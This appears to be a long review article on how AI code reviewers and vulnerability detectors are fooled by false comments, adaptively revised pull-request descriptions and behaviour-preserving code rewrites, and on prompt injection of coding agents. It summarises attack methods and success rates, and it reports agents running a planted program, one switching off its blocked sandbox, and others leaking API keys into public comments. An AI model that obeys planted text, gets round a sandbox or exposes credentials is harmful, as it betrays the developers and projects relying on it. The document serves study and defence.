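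| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Twenty comments may take up a noticeable part of a small script but almost nothing of a large one. The group below 1% therefore contains more than its share of large scripts, and the models detected few of these even without added comments. Scripts over 3 MB made up a third of the collection. Suppose they made up half of this group. The models detected about 91% of the smaller scripts on average, so detection in the group would be about 54% even if the comments had no effect at all:

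0.5 × 17.6% + 0.5 × 91% ≈ 54%

Within each size range, adding 20 comments changed detection by about seven points at most, and that was in a range with only three scripts. Sparse comments therefore probably caused little of the drop from 67% to 53%. The same problem affects the other end of Cloudflare's comparison. When comments took up more than a quarter of a script, the models detected about 98% or more, but only small scripts are likely to reach that share, and the models detected nearly all of those anyway. The figures for individual models are more reliable, because they compare the same 100 scripts with and without comments. (Cloudflare's total of 18,400 requests also fits eight models better than the seven it lists, so the grouped results may include one that is missing from the list.)

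File size affected detection far more than comments did. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. Cloudflare attributes this to scripts exceeding the models' input limits and to a few malicious lines going unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones from a common software library. The input limits may explain most of the result. The largest limit was 2.8 MB, so no model received the whole of any script over 3 MB, and the researchers may have cut off the malicious part. Whichever reason applies, an attacker can hide a malicious script without any false claim by padding it with a large, legitimate library.

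### When the user calls the code safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues first put the false claim in the model's own instructions, which favours deception even more. They used the 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files described earlier and changed only the prompt, which contained either no hint, a mild suggestion that the code was secure, or a firm statement that it did not contain particular types of flaw.

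| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, no hint | Vulnerable files flagged, mild suggestion | Vulnerable files flagged, firm claim | Patched files flagged, firm claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 94.7% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
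| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files without a hint, but only 3.6% after the firm claim in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that could be chance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The mild suggestion swayed two models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate falling from 68.4% to 14.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 97.2% to 74.1%.

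The claim also reduced alarms on patched files, so part of its effect was to make the models less likely to report flaws in general. The two newest models still recognised about as many of the real flaws as before, because the alarms that disappeared were mostly ones with the wrong explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 named the real flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files without a hint and about 55% after the firm claim, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 41% to 44%. GPT-4o-mini correctly explained only eight of the 247 flaws after the firm claim.

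Because the claim was in the prompt, these figures measure how much weight a model gives to a statement from its user, not how well an outsider's attack would work. They also suggest that newer models are harder to sway with an unsupported claim, although six models are too few to establish a trend.

### Descriptions revised after each rejection

For the attack, Alexopoulos and colleagues used only text that an outsider can write. They chose 33 published vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit as an automated reviewer. For each vulnerability, they wrote a pull request that restored the flaw by reversing the original repair, and submitted it to a private copy of the review system. The project's history still contained the repair and often the reason for it, which gave the reviewer an advantage. But the researchers allowed Claude Code only to read and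 search, not to run the project's code.

When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code approved one of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit approved three of its 16. The flaw that Claude Code missed affects only a configuration that the project advises against. CodeRabbit's three approvals resulted from a bug in CodeRabbit. After the researchers simulated a fix for the bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three pull requests in each of five repeat reviews.

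Fixed templates had almost no effect. The researchers tried eight combinations of standard claims on each flaw, 264 tests in all, and gained one extra approval. It came from CodeRabbit, which rejected the same pull request in all five repeat reviews. Some templates gave the attack away, because reviewers flagged that the code did the opposite of what the description claimed and treated assertions of expertise as suspicious. One template made Claude Code reject the pull request that it had approved with a plain description.

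In the adaptive attack, a language model wrote a description specific to each change and revised it after each rejection. It could also edit comments and the commit message, but it did not change the working code.

| Description | Approved by Claude Code | Approved by CodeRabbit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First version by the attacking model | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| After up to two revisions | 13 of 17 | 10 of 16 |
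| After up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Code approved all 17 pull requests within four revisions, while CodeRabbit took longer to persuade. Four of the 32 successes had already passed with a plain description. Of the 29 flaws that the reviewers initially rejected, the attack got 28 approved, so its success rate is still 97%. The exception was a flaw that let an attacker run code through `eval`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit objected to `eval` every time, regardless of the description.

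The procedure stops at the first approval, so a lucky result would count as a success. To check for this, the researchers had every approved pull request reviewed five more times. Claude Code approved it again in 76% of these reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. An attacker who submits the finished text once therefore has about a three in four chance of success against Claude Code and a two in three chance against CodeRabbit. These rates are a better guide to the danger for a real project than the higher 97% figure.

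The approval rates after revision are still far above what luck would produce, and the attacker gained much more from the reviewers' objections than from extra attempts. When the researchers repeatedly submitted the pull requests that had failed with plain descriptions, Claude Code approved 4% and CodeRabbit 8%. For the 17 flaws that had passed only after revision, they also generated ten new descriptions each without showing the attacking model any objections. Claude Code approved 14% of these and CodeRabbit 4%, and none passed all five repeat reviews.

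The objections showed the attacking model which points it had to answer, and it built arguments from details of the changed code. CodeRabbit's reviews revealed even more because they listed the searches it had run. In one case, CodeRabbit had searched a page template for the function that makes text safe to display. The attacking model put the function's name in a comment. The next search found the name there, and CodeRabbit dropped its objection even though the page was still vulnerable.

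Two features of the test limit how far the results apply. Against Claude Code, the same model served as attacker and reviewer, which may have made the attacker unusually good at finding arguments that the reviewer would accept. The researchers did not show the pull requests to human reviewers, who they expect would have found them suspicious.

### How much the attacker's effort explains

Thornton's comments and the templates of Alexopoulos and colleagues were fixed attacks, and both failed. Descriptions that a model wrote for each change succeeded in 15 of 33 cases at the first attempt and in 32 after revision. But the two studies also used different code and models, so the comparison does not prove that tailoring and revision made the difference. Wu and Nita-Rotaru provide better evidence, because they tried both kinds of attack on the same four detectors. They had a model write 125 functions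 with a null-pointer flaw and then try to hide each flaw with comments.

| Detector | Flaws hidden by one fixed comment | Flaws hidden by at least one of ten tailored comments | Flaws hidden after up to five rounds of revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVul | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The fixed comment stated that the pointer was not null. For the tailored comments, the attacking model read the detector's explanation, identified the assumption its verdict depended on, and wrote false statements that contradicted that assumption. The attack also worked on use-after-free, another memory flaw, hiding between 73% and 100% of the cases the detectors had found.

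Some of the difference comes from the number of attempts. The last column counts a flaw as hidden if any of up to 60 comments changed the verdict, and with so many attempts, a detector that varies from run to run will sometimes change its verdict by chance. Single attempts give a fairer comparison. Across the four detectors, the fixed one-line comment hid about 9% of the flaws, while a one-line comment written in response to the detector's explanation hid 32% at the first attempt. Tailoring the comment therefore had a large effect of its own, although the success rate was much lower than in the table's last column.

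The four detectors, which all run on small or old models, were also easier targets than Thornton's commercial models. VulTrial's debate between several model instances helped the attacker. One instance was assigned to defend the submitted code, and in 30% of the successful attacks it used the false comment to argue against the instance that had detected the flaw.

### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

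False claims are more persuasive for some types of flaw than for others. Whether a missing null check is dangerous often depends on the code that calls the function, and the detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked could not check statements about that code. By contrast, an SQL command built by joining strings and a call to `eval` are familiar danger signs in the visible code. This probably helped the models in Thornton's test, where many flaws were visible in a few lines. Some of his false comments also referred to protections outside the program, so a claim that a model cannot check does not always persuade it.

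Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested this more directly by attaching different misleading descriptions to the same code changes. They reversed 150 fixes for known vulnerabilities and presented each reversal as a pull request with 15 types of description. Language models wrote the descriptions in advance and did not revise them. Eight models then reviewed 1,062 of these pull requests. The reviewing models could read and search the project, but their instructions did not mention security.

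The most effective descriptions included those that appealed to something outside the project, such as claims that an earlier review had already approved the change or that a new version of another package required it. Reviewers caught more of the descriptions that the changed lines contradicted, such as a claim to have added tests when the pull request contained none. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was most susceptible to claims of earlier approval. When the changes it had approved with such a claim came with other descriptions instead, it rejected more than 80% of them. Each review ran only once, so some of those reversals may be random, but chance is unlikely to explain so many.

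Some models were much harder to persuade than others. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more of the pull requests under every type of description, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective types. When the description stressed how delay would harm people, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the pull requests and DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's reviews described the justification as fabricated or the submission as an attack, compared with fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's.

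Melo and colleagues did not include a plain description for comparison, so their figures cannot show how many approvals the misleading text caused. In some cases, the reviewer may have missed the flaw anyway. They also kept a pull request only if at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had wrongly approved it. This excluded the easiest cases and makes those two models look worse than they would on the full set. A rejection also does not always mean the reviewer understood the danger. For use-after-free flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the security problem as its reason in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. They often described the memory error correctly without explaining what an attacker could do with it.

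The purpose of the review also matters. Cloudflare's models were looking for malicious intent, and a comment that pleads with an AI reviewer is a sign of that intent. A well-written false explanation does not stand out in a pull request, because pull requests normally come with explanations.

### Tests on newer reviewers

The successful attacks described so far were mostly against models from 2025 or earlier. Alexopoulos and colleagues, for example, tested their pull-request attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026, Gong, Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of attack against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. They used 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit to confirm that the approved code was still vulnerable. The attacker had five rounds and could see the reviewer's objections after each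 one.

The researchers compared attacks through descriptions and comments, including the methods of Alexopoulos and colleagues and of Wu and Nita-Rotaru, with a new attack that also changed the working code. The new attack succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text attack against Claude Sonnet 5, and 12.5 times as often against GPT-5.5. Since no attack can succeed in more than 100% of cases, the best text attack succeeded in at most 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 (100 ÷ 2.5) and 8% against GPT-5.5 (100 ÷ 12.5). Both limits are far below the 97% that Alexopoulos and colleagues reported.

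The smaller number of rounds does not explain the difference, at least for the Claude models, because Claude Code had approved all 17 pull requests within four revisions. The newer models may be better at checking claims, but the reviewers in this test could also run the code and were told to inspect every changed part independently and confirm that earlier problems were fixed. One reviewer found a faulty path check in SEND, a package that delivers files to web browsers. It kept requesting changes when the attacker altered only the description or the comments, because those edits left the check broken. The test does not show how much of the resistance came from the models and how much from the way the researchers used them.

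False text still helped an attacker who could also change the code. Gong and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded more than twice as often when the attacker also edited descriptions and replied to the reviewer as when the attacker changed only the code.

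## Can a flaw be hidden by rewriting code without changing what it does?

Attacks on the newest reviewers worked best when the attacker could change the working code as well as the text around it. Programmers can write code that does the same thing in many ways, so an attacker can change it a great deal and keep the flaw. The following version of the login function does exactly what the original does.

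```python
def login(request, db):
    a = request.form["name"]
    b = request.form["password"]
    c = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + a
    c = c + "' AND password = '" + b + "'"
    return db.execute(c).fetchone()
```

The variables have new names and the function builds the command in two steps, but the database receives the same text and the injection still works. If two programs behave alike for every input, a sound detector should give both the same verdict. Researchers can test this even when they are unsure whether the code is vulnerable, because different verdicts on equivalent programs cannot both be right. But a detector that passes is not necessarily accurate, since one that flags every function would also pass.

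### Five edits and two checks

Sun and colleagues, who searched for strings that push a model towards the verdict "benign", placed these strings in C and C++ functions through five kinds of edit:

- a new name for a variable
- a comment above the function
- an unused macro, which is an abbreviation that the preprocessor, the first stage of compilation, would expand if the code used it
- text in a block that the preprocessor skips
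- a branch that never runs because its condition is always false

They first used a parser to compare each edited function with the original, and in more than 99% of cases the edit added no syntax errors. They then ran the gcc compiler on 1,434 functions that it could check without the rest of their programs. Gcc accepted all of them after four of the edits, and 1,303 (91%) after the renaming. The other 131 failed because names in them clashed with names from C's standard headers, and the researchers counted such cases as failed attacks.

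Neither check runs the code. This matters little for comments and skipped blocks, since the compiler discards them. Renaming is less certain to preserve behaviour, because code can still compile after an edit that changes what it does, such as one that also alters text the program looks up. The checks also cannot show that a function was vulnerable before the edit. Two of the three public collections that supplied the functions have known labelling errors, so some changed verdicts may be on functions that had no flaw to hide.

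### How many detections survive

The test used 5,000 functions labelled vulnerable. The researchers ran their search on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, and applied the resulting strings, unchanged, to six other models. This is a transferred attack, which requires no access to the target's internals. For three open models, they also ran a white-box attack, in which the search runs on the target itself.

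Their main measure is complete resistance, the share of detected flaws that the model still reports after every one of the five edits, each applied separately:

complete resistance = flaws still reported after each edit / flaws reported in the unaltered code

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Complete resistance, transferred | Complete resistance, white-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
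| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | – | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% | – |

CodeAstra, a small model trained to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 of the 5,000 functions before the attack. In the white-box attack, the unused macro alone hid 3,415 of these, and the other four edits hid 35 of the remaining 39. CodeAstra still flagged the last four (0.12% of the 3,454) whichever edit was used. With transferred strings, the figure was 5%, or about 173 functions.

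The fall from 3,454 to 4 shows how easily an attacker can change CodeAstra's answer, but the attack removed little real protection. Even before it, CodeAstra flagged 70% of sound functions, a slightly higher percentage than for vulnerable ones, so its alerts did not help tell the two apart.

GPT-4o did distinguish the two groups, though weakly. Putting text in a skipped block made it miss 72% of the flaws it had detected, and for 87% of them at least one of the five edits worked. An attacker who always chose an edit that worked would cut its recall from 46% to 6%. GPT-5-mini was much more robust. No single edit hid more than 28% of the flaws it had detected, and at least one edit worked for 44% of them, so the same attacker would cut its recall from 74% to 41%. If the edits had worked independently, 34% of its detections would have survived all five. In fact 56% did, so the edits tended to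 hide the same flaws.

An attacker can find the right edit for each function only by trying edits on the detector or a copy of it. An attacker who has to choose one edit in advance would get the lower, single-edit success rate. But complete resistance can only fall as researchers add more edits to the list, so GPT-5-mini's 56% is not guaranteed to hold.

GPT-5-mini's advantage over GPT-4o has more than one possible cause. It flagged over half of the sound functions, and a model that readily answers "vulnerable" is harder to switch to "benign". It also reasons before it answers, whereas the instructions allowed only a verdict and the name of the vulnerable variable, so GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first. Random variation probably played a small part, since none of the 228 sound functions that GPT-5-mini had cleared was flagged after the edits.

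### What optimisation adds

Most of a comment's effect comes from the search used to optimise it. Sun and colleagues found that optimised comments hid 91.5% of the detected flaws, while comments filled with random tokens of the same length hid 13.2%.

The evidence for renaming is weaker. Random new names hid between 7% and 30% of the flaws, depending on the model, while optimised names transferred from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B hid between 1% and 35%. Optimised names were far more effective when the researchers searched for them using the target model itself. For CodeAstra, the share of flaws hidden rose from 5% to 85%.

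The fixed text around the string in the unused macro contained words that suggested safe code, so part of the macro's effect may come from a false safety claim. The macro hid 87% of StarCoder2's detections with a transferred string and 85% with a string optimised on StarCoder2 itself, while each of the other four transferred edits hid 4% or less. If the string caused most of the effect, one would expect the optimised string to hide more. Testing a random string in the same macro would have shown whether the choice of string mattered, but the random tests covered only comments and names.

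A simpler method worked about as well as the search. Putting a ready-made "benign" answer in a comment, in the format the model had to use, hid between 55% and 99% of the flaws. The researchers treated this as a separate weakness because it exploits the output format rather than the model's understanding of code. The attacker has to know or guess the format but doesn't need access to any model's internals.

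### From one model to another

Because the attack transfers between models, an attacker needs to search only once, on an open model, and can then use the same string in any number of functions, with a single request to the target for each. A white-box search for one type of edit on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The source model has to be reasonably capable. Against that Qwen model, names optimised on two much smaller models of the same family hid 6% to 7% of the flaws. Names from the 14-billion-parameter version hid 27%, and names optimised on the target itself hid 93%. A stronger source helped little against GPT-5-mini. Names from the 32-billion-parameter model hid 13% of the flaws, and names from the smaller one hid 11%. So a poor choice of source model doesn't seem to explain GPT-5-mini's resistance, at least for renaming.

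A string optimised on one model sometimes hides more of a second model's detections than a string optimised on the second model itself. A comment optimised on Qwen hid 65% of Llama's detections, while one optimised on Llama hid 42%. A search can get stuck on a mediocre string, so even a white-box result does not show the worst an attacker could do. The results also depend on which ten functions the search uses. Across three different sets of functions, renaming hid an average of 31% of Llama's detections, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

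The strings did not depend on the exact instructions either. Two of them hid at least 97% of flaws when the researchers replaced the original instructions with a short question they had not used in the search.

A real pipeline would often be harder to attack than the one in this test. The models saw isolated functions and could not open other files or run a compiler, and no static analyser or human reviewer also checked the code. The optimised names often look unnatural, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so a naming rule or an attentive reviewer might catch them. The attack is most relevant to pipelines that merge code based only on the model's assessment.

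### Rewriting guided by the detector's answers

Two other methods need neither a model's internals nor a similar open model. The attacker submits code, reads the verdict and tries again. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shield broken*, present SVulAttack, which uses only the label "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". It estimates which statements in the code matter most to the verdict, then searches for a combination of edits to them that doesn't change what the code does. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested it on eight detectors, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. Against LineVul, a small model built for vulnerability detection, SVulAttack succeeded in 49% of cases, compared with about 20% and 14% for two earlier methods. LineVul is much smaller than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so this result is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds against those models.

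Jung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvCodeGen*, also assume that the attacker sees only the detector's answers, but they use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the code. The model rewrites a function using one of 19 rules, such as turning one kind of loop into another, adding a level of nesting or splitting a calculation into steps. If the detector still reports the flaw, the system applies another rule, for up to four rounds. They tested the attack on six models with 60 million to three billion parameters, each trained further to classify functions.

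AdvCodeGen hid 51% of the flaws on average, while four earlier methods that mainly rename variables or make other small local edits hid between 11% and 17%. Much of the gain came from having a language model rewrite the code. Asking the model for a rewrite without mentioning the detector hid 34% of the flaws, and explicitly asking it to evade the detector hid 30%. These detectors could therefore miss a flaw after a coding assistant does an ordinary clean-up, even with no attacker involved.

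AdvCodeGen hid 72% of the flaws that the detector UniXcoder had found in BigVul, a collection of functions linked to CVE entries, but only 28% of those it had found in Devign, a collection from four open-source projects. UniXcoder had scored very well on BigVul and poorly on Devign, and Sun and colleagues note that early collections such as BigVul have overlaps between training and test data. A detector may therefore have learned to recognise particular code from BigVul, which rewriting can easily prevent. In another test of UniXcoder, *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that four fixed rewrites lowered its performance by only 0.1% on average. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the average can stay almost the same when verdicts change in both directions.

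Rewriting code is also more likely to change its behaviour than adding a comment is. BigVul and Devign have no tests that could reveal such changes, so Jung and colleagues applied their rules to 160 programming exercises that did. All 160 still passed after one rewrite, but only 149 (93%) passed after four. One of the published examples can change behaviour because it replaces an `if` statement with a `switch` that handles only the value 1. In C, an `if` accepts any value except zero, so the two versions take different branches when the value is 2. If a rewrite accidentally removes the flaw, the detector is right to stop reporting it, and counting this as a successful attack makes the success rate too high.

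### When rewriting exposes a flaw

Rewriting code can expose a flaw to a model as well as hide it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, had GPT-4o rewrite 565 vulnerable files in four languages with 19 techniques and gave the results to 15 models. They counted a detection only if the model named the right type of flaw. Depending on the language, rewriting turned a detection into a miss in 7.5% to 10.7% of tests, and a miss into a detection in 6.4% to 8.1%. The total number of detections barely changed, much as Thornton found with false comments.

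This study rewrote code using set techniques and did not adjust the rewrites in response to the models' answers, which probably explains much of the difference from AdvCodeGen. Meaningless names made some models report flaws more often. Qwen2.5 14B reported some flaw in 39% of the C files before renaming and in 80% after it, but named the correct type in only 8% and 17%. A pipeline that blocks code on any alert would have stopped more of the renamed files, but most of the alerts would have led developers to look for the wrong problem. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which describes a detector that uses a graph of the program to select relevant code, reports a similar shift on one test set, where edits raised recall and lowered precision.

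The exception was virtualisation, which translates code into invented instructions and adds a small interpreter to run them. It hid up to about 80% of the detected flaws in C and C++. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on the C files, for example, fell from 29% to 5%. However, the translation is difficult, and GPT-4o may have accidentally removed some of the flaws while doing it. A human reviewer would also question why a readable function had been replaced with invented instructions.

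### Static analysers have gaps too

Most of the edits that misled GPT-4o should not affect CodeQL, which ignores comments and names. It depends on rules about how data moves through library functions. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) tested whether ordinary-looking changes could hide a flaw from CodeQL by exploiting missing rules. For each of 172 paths that CodeQL had correctly reported in real JavaScript packages, they gave a language model the alert and asked it to rewrite one function while keeping the flaw. The rewritten code did not have to behave identically, but the researchers checked by hand that the flaw remained in each successful rewrite.

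With three attempts per path, the model silenced CodeQL on 26% of paths, at about $0.51 per silenced path. When the same model tidied up the same functions without seeing the alerts, CodeQL still reported every path. The typical rewrite changed only three lines. In one case, the original code inserted a visitor's input into an operating-system command by adding strings together. The rewritten code put the pieces in a list and joined them into the same command using a separator that CodeQL's rule did not cover, so the alert disappeared.

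Adding more analysers helped only partly. Of 30 successful rewrites suitable for comparison, 16 (53%) also escaped two other analysers. But Cao and colleagues traced all 70 successful rewrites to seven gaps. Forty-three involved the same gap, in how CodeQL follows data through JavaScript's standard tool for reading web addresses. CodeQL's developers can close such a gap by adding a rule, whereas a language model that misses a flaw has no comparable rule to correct.

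CodeQL could therefore catch many flaws that an attacker hides from a model with comments or strange names, but only if it would also report them without the disguise. It missed most of the known flaws in the project-scale comparison by Li, Jiang and colleagues.

### Are newer models more consistent?

Newer models are better at finding flaws in code rewritten to fool an older one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports a test on vulnerable code altered to evade detectors based on GPT-4. With no hint about the flaw, GPT-4 identified 12% of the vulnerabilities, GPT-5 mini 95% and GPT-5.4 89%. On code altered to evade static analysers, the figures were 36%, 95% and 91%. However, the edits were not designed to fool the newer models, and the figures cover only vulnerable code, so they do not show how many sound functions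 the models would flag.

Tests on agents gave less clear results. Li, Li and colleagues gave 40 of their files to GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and to Codex with GPT-5-Codex. On most of the test sets, the agents found more flaws than the plain models, with or without rewriting, but virtualisation and the insertion of low-level machine instructions still caused some misses. The paper describes the agents as substantially more robust in one passage and as affected almost equally in another. The researchers picked the 40 files because rewriting had changed other models' answers on them most, so the results are weak evidence about typical code. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) is less favourable to agents, as its title indicates.

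The October 2026 attacks by Gong, Zhang and colleagues are a harder test because the attacker revised the code in response to the newer models. GPT-5.5 strongly resisted misleading text but did not show the same resistance to these code changes. However, the revised code did not have to behave identically to the original, as long as the exploit still worked.

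## Can code under review take control of the tool reviewing it?

If a detector only returns verdicts, a disguised flaw that it misses does no harm until someone merges the code, the project releases it, and an attacker finds a running copy and exploits it. A static analyser or a maintainer may still catch the flaw first. An attacker can skip those steps when the detector is an agent that can run commands. If text in the repository gets the agent to run the attacker's program, the attack succeeds during the review, and rejecting the pull request afterwards does not undo it.

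On a developer's computer, an agent's commands usually run with the developer's permissions, so they can read private files and the keys to other services. In a development pipeline, the agent often works on a temporary machine that holds fewer files, but the pipeline gives that machine credentials. An API key lets the agent use a language model at the key owner's expense. A GitHub token lets it post comments and, if the project allows, change the code. Someone who steals a token that can change code may be able to alter the project without a review, and everyone who installs the next release would receive the altered version. An agent that cannot run commands can still leak a secret if it can read the secret and write a public comment.

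### A security review that ran the attacker's program

On 8 July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research institute that opposes the use of AI agents in critical infrastructure, published a demonstration called "Friendly Fire". They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They then asked Claude Code and Codex, in one ordinary sentence, to test the library's security. The added documentation recommended a security check, and that check started a hidden stand-in for an attacker's program. Both agents ran it without asking the user.

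Nothing in geopy's own code used the hidden program, so in this case the security review itself created the danger. A developer who installed the library without having an agent review it would not have triggered the attack.

Khlaaf and Milanov tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Users can set these agents to ask before every command or to run everything without asking. The researchers chose a setting in between, called auto-mode by Anthropic and auto-review by OpenAI, in which an AI classifier approves the agent's requests that it rates as safe. Users have to switch these modes on (The Hacker News, 2026), and they have good reason to if they want an agent to work through a large code base unattended.

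The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They report repeating it successfully many times, but they give no success rate and note that the agents' behaviour varies between runs. Even a low success rate would matter for a popular library. If the attack worked in 5% of reviews and 100 companies each reviewed the library once, an average of five would run the attacker's program. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

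Khlaaf and Milanov ended the demonstration once the program had run, without trying to gain further permissions or reach other machines. They removed the harmful part from the version they published. The Hacker News knew of no real attacker who had used the method.

### Why automatic approval failed

The classifier decides whether a command is safe, but here the attacker had supplied much of the evidence. The user had asked for security testing, and the documentation described the check as security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the check also referred to familiar security tools, and the hidden program appeared to match harmless source code. Running it therefore looked like a normal part of the job. The text contained none of the openly harmful orders that safeguards are good at recognising.

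A command also reveals little about what a program will do. The command that starts a project's tests looks the same whether the tests are harmless or malicious. To tell them apart, the classifier would have to determine how the program behaves, which was the purpose of the security review. Claude Code often examines a program before running it, but the researchers had designed theirs to pass inspection.

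In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Better detection alone would not have prevented the attack in those runs, because the agent did not treat the discrepancy as a reason to stop. When asked directly whether they saw any prompt injection in the library, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none.

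Requiring a person to approve every command would have given someone a chance to object, but Khlaaf and Milanov argue that frequent requests for approval cause what Anthropic calls "prompt fatigue", much as false alarms cause alert fatigue. A developer without security training might also not notice anything odd about a command presented as a security check.

A test of Cursor, another coding assistant, shows that a single approval can offer little protection. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the company Forever Security made a web page with a harmless-looking button that concealed a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, which the user could approve by pressing one key. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the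 page told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Forever used it only to open a calculator. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it.

### Is this a fault of the model or of the setup?

Friendly Fire fell outside the scope of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for reporting security flaws, but Khlaaf and Milanov contacted both companies and offered to help them reproduce the attack. ITPro asked both companies for comment and had received no reply when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. In July, users had no patch to install.

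Khlaaf and Milanov believe that no change to the model can remove the weakness, because language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. They advise against letting any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems read untrusted material. They extend this advice to agents that can do neither but whose output informs security decisions. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of the agents that companies now use to look for vulnerabilities.

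Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training cannot solve the problem, but he disputes the wider conclusion about defensive work. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the danger comes from a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. He recommends separating those capabilities.

The experiment fits Mahammadli's narrower conclusion better. Four models from two companies failed against the same attack, which is good evidence that they share a weakness but cannot show that every future model will have it. The researchers also did not test how much harm the program could have done on a machine with no credentials and nothing worth stealing. They note that attackers can sometimes escape from a sandbox and cite two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but they did not demonstrate an escape.

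### Agents that a stranger can start

Friendly Fire requires someone to request a review of the altered library. In a development pipeline, outsiders may be able to start the agent themselves by opening a pull request or an issue on a public project.

Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities in pull requests. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's instructions. Guan wrote a title that made the agent run commands, and the agent published an API key and a GitHub token, presented as security findings, in a comment on the pull request. An attacker could have read the credentials there without needing a server to receive them. Anthropic gave the flaw a severity score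 of 9.4 out of 10.

The group called the attack "Comment and Control" and used versions of it on two other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key in a comment on an issue. GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because someone at the project first had to assign it an issue containing hidden text. Guan also got past GitHub's three other protections, which hid credentials from the agent's commands, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network access. The vendors paid rewards for the reports, but none issued a CVE entry or a public warning, according to Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*. Guan said some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out.

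Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells AI-based security testing, found more flaws of this type and presented them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex on the vendors' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that the vendors gave customers similar default settings, so customers could have the same weaknesses.

| Agent | What Novee demonstrated | Vendor's response |
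|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Running code on the pipeline's machine, reading its files, and stealing API keys and GitHub tokens | Several rounds of patches and rewards |
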